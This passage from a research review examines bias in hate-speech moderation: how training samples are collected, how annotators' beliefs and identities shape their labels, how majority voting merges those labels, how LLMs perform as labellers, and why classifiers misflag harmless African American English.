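These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates don't apply to ordinary mentions of transgender people. The students' sample was designed to include extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students disagreed with each other on about 15% of their decisions.

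The cause is uncertain too. The word list, which flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, flagged 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Most of the listed words are sexual, so the guard models may have flagged sentences for their sexual language rather than for mentioning a transgender person. Sexual language may also explain the study's most extreme result, in which Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. The word list flagged 99.3% of the same sentences. Comparing only sentences without listed words would help to separate the two explanations.

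The difference could still harm these communities even if sexual language explains all of it. If much of a model's training text about transgender people is pornography, the model has few ordinary mentions to learn from, and a word list that also removes sex education or memoirs leaves even fewer.

### Do language models fail on thinly covered categories?

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten human-labelled datasets covering slurs, sexism, racism, protest and everyday emotion, and converted every label to "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's moderation system achieved a macro F1 of 0.77 (out of 1), Llama Guard 0.74 and ShieldGemma 0.61. All three did worse on slurs and implied hate than on openly emotional comments. Llama Guard, for example, passed a tweet expressing surprise that a woman could park well.

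Machlovi and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the moderators' training data, but they didn't measure that data. Implied hate may be hard to detect because it is rare in the data or because it requires more inference, and these scores don't show which. ShieldGemma's probabilities also collapsed when the researchers put several safety policies into one prompt.

Some of the errors are in the benchmark itself. It labels only 654 of its 36,050 comments containing slurs as safe. The "unsafe" ones include non-derogatory uses and words that also have a harmless meaning, so a moderator that correctly left such a comment alone would be marked wrong. The benchmark also labels as unsafe a tweet reporting that police had fired more tear gas while a crowd called for peace. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma reasonably classified it as safe.

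The researchers' own model, SafePhi, offers a better test of whether broader data help. They trained it on the combined datasets, and it scored 0.89 on unseen comments from them, but only 0.53 on a separate collection of hateful tweets, where Llama Guard scored 0.66. Training on ten datasets with 49 categories was not enough to prepare it for an eleventh, much the same problem that Wiegand and colleagues found with older classifiers. Machlovi and colleagues recommend using such models as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to people from varied backgrounds.

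### Languages with little data

Of the 492 datasets in Yu and colleagues' review, 298 were in English and 37 in Arabic, the next most common language. Eleven were in Urdu, two in Kazakh and one in Malay. The review covered only papers written in English, so it probably missed some work in other languages. Almost every dataset before 2017 was in English, so the balance was improving.

Even English-language data leave out many speakers. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1% and Nigeria 0.03%, despite having tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so the true gaps are probably smaller, but a model trained on C4 would still learn from relatively little Nigerian English.

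Developers can fill some gaps by translating datasets or by relying on a multilingual model to apply what it learned in one language to another. This works best if hate takes similar forms in both languages. Yu and colleagues found that religion was the most common target in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian datasets, while gender was the most common in Spanish and French ones. A model trained mainly on Spanish examples of hate could miss religious insults in Indonesian even if it could translate every word correctly.

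Meta says its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to local code words, slang, emoji and "niche subcultures". Wider coverage is plausible, because LLMs have probably seen at least some text in many languages that have no hate speech dataset. But the systems may still be inaccurate in languages they cover, and the 98% could include some of the people most at risk of mistakes. If Meta counts everyone who speaks at least one supported language, it would include a person who speaks Spanish and Quechua even if its systems can't moderate their Quechua posts.

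## Who labels the data and how their votes are merged

Labeling can bias a classifier even when its training posts come from every community. The team building it must decide who labels the posts, what to ask them and how to combine several answers into one label. Developers face the same choices when they collect preference data for language models.

Three gay annotators may label the Pride caption differently from three straight ones. The straight annotators may change their answers if the instructions include an exception for reclaimed slurs. A majority vote will hide any remaining disagreement.

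Annotator bias is a systematic difference between how people with a particular trait or belief label posts and how other people label the same posts under the same instructions.

### What annotators believe

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post seemed to them, then answered questions about their attitudes, including some from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

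People who scored higher on that scale saw less racism in the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs could account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. The ratings also correlated with the belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted (−0.47), conservative politics (−0.44) and the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53).

Race made less difference. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 and white participants rated it 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they thought the posts were. A platform could therefore recruit a racially balanced team and still get labels that understate anti-Black hate. Selecting annotators by their beliefs might work better, but it would expose the platform to accusations that it had chosen the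 answer in advance.

Sap and colleagues then ran a study closer to how teams build real datasets, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. Annotators' racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but their political leaning was no longer a significant predictor.

The same annotators can be lenient about one kind of post and strict about another. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist in the larger group of participants, but they found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). In the study with more posts, they also rated posts containing a commonly reclaimed form of the n-word as more racist. Their labels could contribute to moderating racism too little and reclaimed slurs too much. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, which complicates the usual explanation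 for errors on that dialect.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with different people's ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. These results don't fully support their conclusion that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity in a similar way to the first group. The difference between the correlations just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether either set is too low.

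### Choosing annotators by identity

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues set up three pools of American annotators: African American people, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third were a general sample.

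Overall, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly (odds ratio 0.986). The control pool was less likely to see identity attacks than either the LGBTQ pool (0.905) or the African American pool (0.942), but more likely than the African American pool to see insults (1.066).

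The pools disagreed in both directions, which isn't visible in the averages. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Four of the five control annotators marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ annotators did. All five LGBTQ annotators said a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour was toxic, while all five control annotators said it wasn't.

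Those comments came from the hundred with the largest differences, so they are not typical. Two panels of five from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point, which presumably accounts for part of the 12%. But recruitment may have made the pools more alike. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and they received an explanation when they got one wrong. This probably excluded some people whose idea of toxicity differed from Google's, although the questions avoided ambiguous examples about the two communities.

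Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, real news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |
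| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

Neither specialised pool produced the best classifier on every test. The differences are hard to interpret because the test sets' labels did not come from specialised pools. A classifier that had learned to judge comments as LGBTQ annotators do would be marked wrong wherever those annotators disagreed with the test labels.

One comment supported LGBT people and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The classifier trained on control labels scored it 0.520, and the one trained on LGBTQ labels scored it 0.115. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first classifier would flag the comment.

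### Disagreement is not the same as bias

Annotators might react differently to hate against different groups. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, using a public dataset of 39,565 social media posts. More than 8,000 annotators had given the posts about 136,000 labels of "hate", "not hate" or "maybe". For each pairing of annotator and target traits, such as Christian annotators and gay targets, the researchers compared the labels from annotators with the annotator trait to the labels other annotators gave the same posts.

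Let *O* be the number of comparisons in which the group gave the more hateful label, *U* the number in which it gave the less hateful one and *E* the number in which the labels matched. Giorgi and colleagues define two measures:

- Intensity = (*O* − *U*) / (*O* + *U*), which runs from −1 to 1 and shows which way the disagreements lean.
- Prevalence = (*O* + *U*) / (*O* + *U* + *E*), the share of comparisons in which the labels differ.

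Suppose young annotators and everyone else disagree in 40 of 100 comparisons. If the young annotators gave the more hateful label in 20 of those 40, the intensity is 0 and there is no bias in this sense, no matter how often the two groups disagree. If they gave it in 36, the intensity is (36 − 4) / 40 = 0.8. Prevalence is 0.4 in both cases, so a team that checked only agreement would not notice the difference.

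Giorgi and colleagues found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 pairings, most of them mild. Teenagers and young adults tended to see less hate than other annotators, and older people tended to see more. Of the 29 groups tested on content aimed at their own group, ten rated it as significantly more hateful than outsiders did, six rated it as less hateful and 13 showed no significant difference.

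The study's terms "overestimate" and "underestimate" mean only that a group differs from other annotators, since there is no agreed true label. Its significance threshold was lenient (*p* < 0.1). Each annotator labelled about 17 posts, so a few unusual people in a smaller group could produce what looks like a group difference.

### Why demographics predict individuals so poorly

Other researchers have found that an annotator's demographics barely help to predict their labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output layer for each person. Adding layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. For women's labels, macro F1 was 62.23 without the gender layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 when the researchers assigned people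 to groups at random.

The ecological fallacy in the title of Orlikowski and colleagues' paper is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Their model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which probably made the annotator's gender or age redundant. They did not test race, and they expect demographics to help more when posts are about the groups in question.

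*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, found few significant differences between male and female annotators. This is weak evidence about moderation, because none of its four tasks involved hate speech, and one asked people how similar two words were. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined sexism labels and found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Annotators' gender and age had no significant effect, but their ethnicity and region did.

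Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a way to reconcile these results with the group differences. They treat a person's label as the sum of three parts:

label = baseline for the post + shift for the person's demographics + individual variation

Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same post. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. But a demographic shift too small to help predict one person's label can still be obvious in the average of a hundred people's labels, because averaging *n* independent people reduces the variance from individual differences from σ² to σ²/*n* and leaves the demographic shift the same size.

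A large difference between groups can explain little of the variation in individual labels. Suppose a tenth of an annotator pool belongs to the group that a post targets, and 80% of that group call the post hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall, 35% of the pool calls it hateful, so the variance of the votes is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The part due to group membership is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.0225. Membership therefore explains only about 10% of the variation, despite a gap of 50 percentage points, because the group is a small part of the pool and people within each group disagree. So the studies that found little predictive value in demographics don't show that it is safe to ignore who the annotators are.

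### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Sap and colleagues wanted people's own reactions, whereas a platform usually wants annotators to apply its policy, whether they agree with it or not. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive labelling is a kind of survey, so disagreement may be a useful finding. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear.

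Three randomly assigned groups of 20 people received the same 200 tweets. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

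Giving annotators a short definition made no apparent difference. They seem to have fallen back on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the people who were asked for an opinion. Teams that give annotators a sentence or two of instructions may therefore be collecting personal opinions when they think they are collecting judgments based on the instructions.

The form of the question also affects how much annotators agree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. An early pilot used a single overall question, and kappa was only 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement on the main set was higher, at 0.43 on a similar measure,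 Krippendorff's alpha. Annotators agreed more about the topic than about the hostility.

In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) also split the task into smaller questions. They made annotators justify their decisions and checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Annotators in their pilots labelled many tweets about pornography as hateful, so the team rewrote the guidelines. A team that hadn't looked at the reasons for the labels might have trained a classifier to treat sexual content as hate.

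Detailed guidelines reduce the influence of annotators' beliefs, but they don't reduce bias in the rules themselves, such as Facebook's 2017 distinction between "white men" and "black children". No guideline covers every post, so annotators fill the gaps with personal judgement. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse annotators even for prescriptive work.

### From several votes to one label

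Majority voting usually removes careless mistakes, but it can also remove a minority's view. Return to the post that 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else call hateful. If each annotator has probability *p* of calling it hateful, the chance that at least two of three do so is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For three people drawn at random from the whole pool, *p* is 0.35 and the chance that at least two flag the post is 28%. For three members of the targeted group, *p* is 0.8 and the chance is 90%. Switching panels therefore usually reverses the label, even though the post and the instructions are the same.

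| Members of the targeted group on a panel of three | Chance that the majority calls the post hateful |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One | 43% |
| Two | 74% |
| Three | 90% |

A random panel has no member of the group 73% of the time. Reserving one seat for the group raises the chance of a "hateful" label from 28% to 43%, so "not hateful" is still more likely. Hiring more random annotators makes the outcome worse for the group. With 101, the chance of a majority voting "hateful" falls below 1%, because a larger sample more reliably reflects the pool's overall opinion.

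The same arithmetic applies if the group is more lenient. If 80% of gay annotators and 30% of others consider the Pride caption harmless, a random panel of three will call it harmless only 28% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels will learn to remove similar captions.

The group's panel may still be wrong. A fifth of its members disagree, and outsiders may see a problem in some posts that members overlook. But a random panel's majority is not a neutral standard either, because it depends on how many members of each community happen to be in the pool.

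The final labels also depend on how much of the work each annotator does. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) audited HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three of 253 annotators. One annotator had contributed to 5,730 of the final labels, or about 28%. If the work had been divided equally, each would have contributed to about 1.2%.

When three annotators choose between two labels by majority vote, one person's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree. This would almost never happen on a post that everyone recognises as abuse, but it would happen 46% of the time on a post that 35% of people call hateful. A prolific annotator therefore has the most influence on contested posts, where personal views matter most.

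Arhin and colleagues also examined SBIC, a dataset whose annotators were 80% white. They report that 17.4% of the Black annotators disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of the white annotators. The merged labels may therefore fit white annotators better, but "at least once" is a poor measure because someone who labels more posts has more chances to disagree. The share of each person's votes that went against the final label would be more informative.

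### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can train a classifier without first reducing the votes to one answer. The simplest method is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. The post in the example gets a label of 0.35 instead of "not hateful". The classifier can learn that the post is contested, but the minority group's view still counts only in proportion to the group's size. A pool in which 80% of a 10% minority objects can produce the same label as one in which 35% of every group objects.

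Other methods keep track of who cast each vote. A multi-annotator model, such as Orlikowski and colleagues', predicts each person's label separately and merges the predictions later. Röttger and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the make-up of a panel and the model predicts how it would vote. In the example, a platform could choose a jury entirely from the targeted group and get a prediction near 80%. Wang and colleagues' results suggest such predictions are more reliable for a group's average than for any one juror.

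These methods need a lot of data. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* reports that learning from conflicting labels requires "large numbers of judgments for each item". How well a jury of gay annotators works depends on how many gay annotators labelled similar posts. Sap and colleagues had 641 participants but got ratings from all of them on only 15 posts.

Some disagreements arise from missing context, and a better set of labels can separate them out. Arhin and colleagues relabelled samples from three datasets under different assumptions. One label counted certain words as offensive wherever they appeared, and another recorded whether an offensive text could be acceptable if a member of the group it mentioned had said it. The Pride caption could be "offensive" under the first and "normal" under the second without either annotator being wrong. The sample was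 only 100 posts per dataset, labelled by the researchers themselves, and the extra labels did not necessarily make annotators agree more. The researchers judged the new labels to be better because they agreed more closely with automated tools, including Perspective. This is weak evidence, since those tools have biases of their own.

The practical objection to all of this is that a platform must either leave a post up or take it down, so it still has to turn the 35% for the Pride caption into a single decision. Röttger and colleagues think that companies enforcing a content policy need data in which annotators apply that policy consistently, and that opinion data are poorly suited to this. Users also need to know the rules in advance, which is hard if a simulated jury decides each case.

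The objection is right about the final decision, but the votes don't have to be merged before training. A platform that keeps the individual votes can send contested posts to a reviewer, or set a rule that the targeted group's view prevails on slurs used against it. That rule would be controversial, and someone would have to decide which group counts when a post attacks Muslim women and what to do when the group itself is split. A platform that uses a majority vote has also chosen whose view prevails, perhaps without realizing it.

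### When language models do the labelling

LLMs have made labels very cheap. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for people to label 5,000 comments and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974, plus about $6 for another model to find the relevant comments. They trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority votes of human annotators. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better than those trained on human labels. Classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did at least as well as those trained on human labels.

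The LLM labels' advantage came partly from their quantity. The largest LLM training set had 24,774 labels, while the human one had 3,800, each from a single person. The advantage also depended on the questions asked, and appeared only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human annotators.

LLMs also differ from people in how readily they call something hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the human annotators of the dataset that Giorgi and colleagues used. The annotators had answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, which separates the strictness of the rater from the content of the comment. For neighbouring answers *k* − 1 and *k* on a question, where *k* is the more hateful:

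ln[P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before raters say yes to the question, α is how high a bar the rater sets, and τₖ is the extra step needed to move up to answer *k*. Two raters can rank comments in the same order and still give them very different labels if their α values differ.

The models and the people ranked comments similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but the models set a much higher bar for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Across a wider set of 33 models, those with higher general capability scores tended to set a higher bar overall (a correlation of 0.52). A company that upgraded its labelling model could therefore end up with a more permissive classifier without changing its policy. The models also differed from people in how their ratings varied with the group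 a comment targeted.

Researchers disagree about whether LLM labels favour some people's views. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of model, the prompt and the amount of human disagreement predicted an LLM's agreement with annotators far better than demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that LLM labels were closer to those of some groups than others, particularly by race and age. Both findings could be correct, since a group difference can be real but smaller than other influences. But Brown and colleagues' conclusion seems premature, because a demographic effect that explains little of the overall variation can still determine the label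 on posts about one community.

Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person may not restore the missing viewpoints. Giorgi and colleagues gave Solar, a small open model, the traits of each human annotator in turn. It showed significant differences in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings, compared with 900 for people. In the 36 pairings where both showed a bias, the strength of the model's bias was almost unrelated to the strength of people's (a correlation of −0.105). Solar also had biases of its own. With a Christian persona, for example, it under-reported hate against bisexual people compared with its other personas.

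Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, found that assigning an identity to four models changed between about 2% and 12% of their labels. With GPT-4o, switching the assigned identity between Muslim and non-Muslim changed 8.5% of labels on one dataset. They interpret this as evidence of how identity shapes perceptions of hate speech, but no Muslim annotators took part in that comparison. The result shows only that the identity wording affects the model's labels, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

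Newer models may do better, at least at predicting how annotators vote as a group. When Wang and colleagues gave LLMs an annotator's demographics and had them reason about how these might matter, F1 for individual labels rose only from 0.410 to 0.426, but the mean squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who found a post offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of that improvement may come just from getting varied answers, since an average of mixed answers is usually closer to a split vote than a flat yes or no is. Shuffling the demographic profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with their groups, would help show how much the demographics themselves contribute.

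A classifier trained on an LLM's labels can learn the LLM's mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that gender and cultural biases in LLM-generated training data affected models trained on it, though the paper did not study moderation specifically. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, tended to miss abuse. A classifier trained on their labels would probably miss it too.

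Hakimi and colleagues provide the most directly relevant evidence on moderation. Only GPT-5.2 with the two-question prompt matched the human balance between false positives and false negatives. The other versions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, treating criticism of immigration policy as hostility to immigrants. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments as hostile when it answered one question and 21.8% when it answered two, so changing only the prompt could alter what a classifier learned to remove.

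A single HateXplain annotator cast one of the three votes on 28% of the posts, whereas an LLM that labels a whole dataset casts the only vote on every post. Adding votes from more LLMs would help only if they made different mistakes. Agreement among models doesn't prove that they are accurate, since Sachdeva and Boudol found high agreement on the violence question even though the models weren't using its answer scale in a consistent order.

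Hakimi and colleagues recommend that people continue to evaluate the results. Their test labels came from six crowdworkers. A domain expert relabelled a sample and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the comments. This agreement is good evidence that the labels were reasonable overall, but the test can't reveal a blind spot that all six crowdworkers shared.

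## African American English: three explanations for the same errors

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar and vocabulary. In AAE, "he be working out" means "he works out regularly", and "finna" means "about to". Not all Black Americans use AAE, and some people who use it are not Black.

Automated moderation has often treated harmless AAE as abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic. AAE speakers understand the second sentence as non-toxic. The error could come from the posts that developers collected, the people who labelled them or the design of the classifier.

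### The gap in 2019

Sap and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of two Twitter datasets, the Davidson dataset from 2017 and the larger Founta dataset from 2018. Neither dataset recorded the writers' dialect, so the researchers estimated it with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. That model used census data to learn which words were typical of tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. It gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE and a probability of being in "white-aligned" English.

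The network trained on the Davidson dataset mislabeled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. With the Founta dataset, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Davidson network also labeled 7.9% of the offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets harmless, but only 1.1% of the AAE ones. Its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%) because the dataset contained so few harmless AAE tweets that it could mislabel.

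That scarcity also makes the 46.3% imprecise. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov split the data the same way in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) and found only 49 AAE tweets without a toxic label in their Davidson test set. If Sap and colleagues had about as many, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 60%, which is still far above 9%.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simpler classifiers, which used counts of words and short phrases, on five datasets. They tested the classifiers on tweets by people who, according to the same dialect model, mostly used AAE or mostly used white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 17.3% of AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned English users' tweets. All five classifiers flagged AAE users' tweets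 more often in at least one category. Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so these rates measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong.

The dialect estimates are noisy, but random errors would tend to hide a real gap because they mix the two groups together. A more serious problem is that the dialect model relies on words, so a swear word common in AAE could raise both a tweet's dialect score and its toxicity score. Sap and colleagues partly avoided this by also testing tweets from people who had reported their own race. Among these tweets, the Davidson network labeled Black users' tweets offensive about 1.5 times as often as white users', so the dialect model didn't create the whole gap.

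Both studies tested research classifiers that are now old, and their figures don't describe any platform's current system.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Keyword searches collect AAE tweets containing slurs and swear words, but few ordinary ones | Adding randomly chosen AAE tweets, with the same annotators and classifier |
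| Labelling | Annotators unfamiliar with AAE mistake harmless tweets for abuse | Asking AAE speakers to relabel the same tweets |
| Model design | The classifier reacts to individual words and ignores how the writer uses them | Training a classifier that makes better use of context on the same tweets and labels |

An experiment could separate these explanations by combining two ways of collecting tweets, two groups of annotators and two kinds of classifier. Researchers would train a classifier for each of the eight combinations and test it on randomly chosen posts in both dialects, with each post labelled by people who speak its dialect. Existing experiments change only one or two of these three factors at a time.

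### Evidence on sampling

The Davidson dataset came from a Twitter search for terms in Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues explain that people used some of the terms associated with AAE much more often than others on the list, so the search collected a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. The Founta dataset combined a random sample of tweets with tweets containing Hatebase terms. Xia and colleagues found that 97% of the AAE tweets in their test data from the Davidson dataset had a toxic label, compared with 71% for the Founta dataset. The false positive rate for AAE was also lower for the Founta dataset. This fits the sampling explanation, but the two datasets also had different annotators and categories.

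*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides a cleaner test, although it studied requests to image generators instead of social media posts. The researchers had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 Standard American English prompts into AAE and four other varieties. They then trained a small language model to recognise toxic prompts, changing the mix of dialects but not the amount of data. When every training prompt was in Standard English, the false positive rates for the other varieties differed from the Standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell to 5.2 points when 0.5% of the prompts were in other varieties, and to 0.1 when 1% were. It disappeared when all six varieties were equally represented.

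Each translation kept the original prompt's label, so annotators' misreading of dialect could not have caused this gap. Sampling alone can therefore produce dialect bias. But the task was unusually easy, with accuracy close to 100% on balanced data, and results varied a lot between training runs when the data were most unbalanced. The shortage was also different, because Kim and colleagues' most biased model was trained on no AAE at all, whereas the Davidson dataset contains plenty of AAE, nearly all of it labelled toxic.

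### What changed when annotators knew the dialect

To test the labelling explanation, Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the writer's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the writer's likely race directly. Each tweet received five ratings in each group.

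| Share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings of offensiveness to anyone. Only information about race significantly reduced the annotators' own offence.

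Annotators may have understood the tweets better, or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected the results, and 75% of the annotators were white. The second row of the table gives the second explanation some support, since better understanding of the dialect should also have made annotators less offended themselves. The experiment had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so it doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate. A better test would explain unfamiliar phrases without mentioning race, or compare the ratings with those of AAE speakers who were given no hint.

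Other evidence on labelling is mixed. In the 2021 study of annotators' attitudes, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets, but a classifier trained on it still flagged AAE users' tweets as sexist almost twice as often as other people's (2.3% and 1.2%). However, the activists did not necessarily know the dialect, and the tweets they labelled also came from a keyword search.

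Relabelling does seem to help. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to translate tweets from the Founta dataset into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they relabelled the tweet as harmless. A model trained on the new labels had less dialect and racial bias.

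This result doesn't prove that the original annotators were wrong. Changing the labels gives the classifier more AAE examples labeled harmless, as better sampling would. A translation may also soften real abuse, which would make the new label wrong.

### Swear words or grammar?

If classifiers depend mainly on individual words, changing those words should change their outputs. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account, on the Davidson and Founta datasets. They replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

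| Share of tweets flagged | Original | Swear words replaced | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson model: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Davidson model: hate | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Founta model: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |
| Founta model: hate | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

Swear words mattered, but both models still flagged more than half of the edited tweets. Some of these may have been abusive whatever the wording. The editing was also imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, it removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

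Harris and colleagues also looked for four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be" and multiple negatives. For the three kinds with enough examples, the Davidson model labeled between 27.9% and 28.7% of tweets offensive, almost the same share as for AAE tweets overall. They conclude that grammar had little effect. But every tweet in the comparison was probably in AAE, so the experiment couldn't show whether AAE grammar made a tweet more likely to be labeled offensive than Standard English grammar would. It also didn't measure how much replacing swear words narrowed the gap between dialects, because it included no white-aligned tweets.

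In Davidson and colleagues' study, the Founta classifier put 28.9% of AAE users' tweets and 14.1% of other users' tweets in its hateful or abusive categories, a gap of 14.8 points. When a tweet contained the n-word in the spelling usual in AAE, or the b-word, the classifier flagged it more than 99% of the time for both groups. But those words appeared in at most 4% of AAE users' tweets and about 0.65% of the others. On these figures, even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing them, those tweets would account for only about 3.3 points of the gap, so most of it came from tweets containing neither word.

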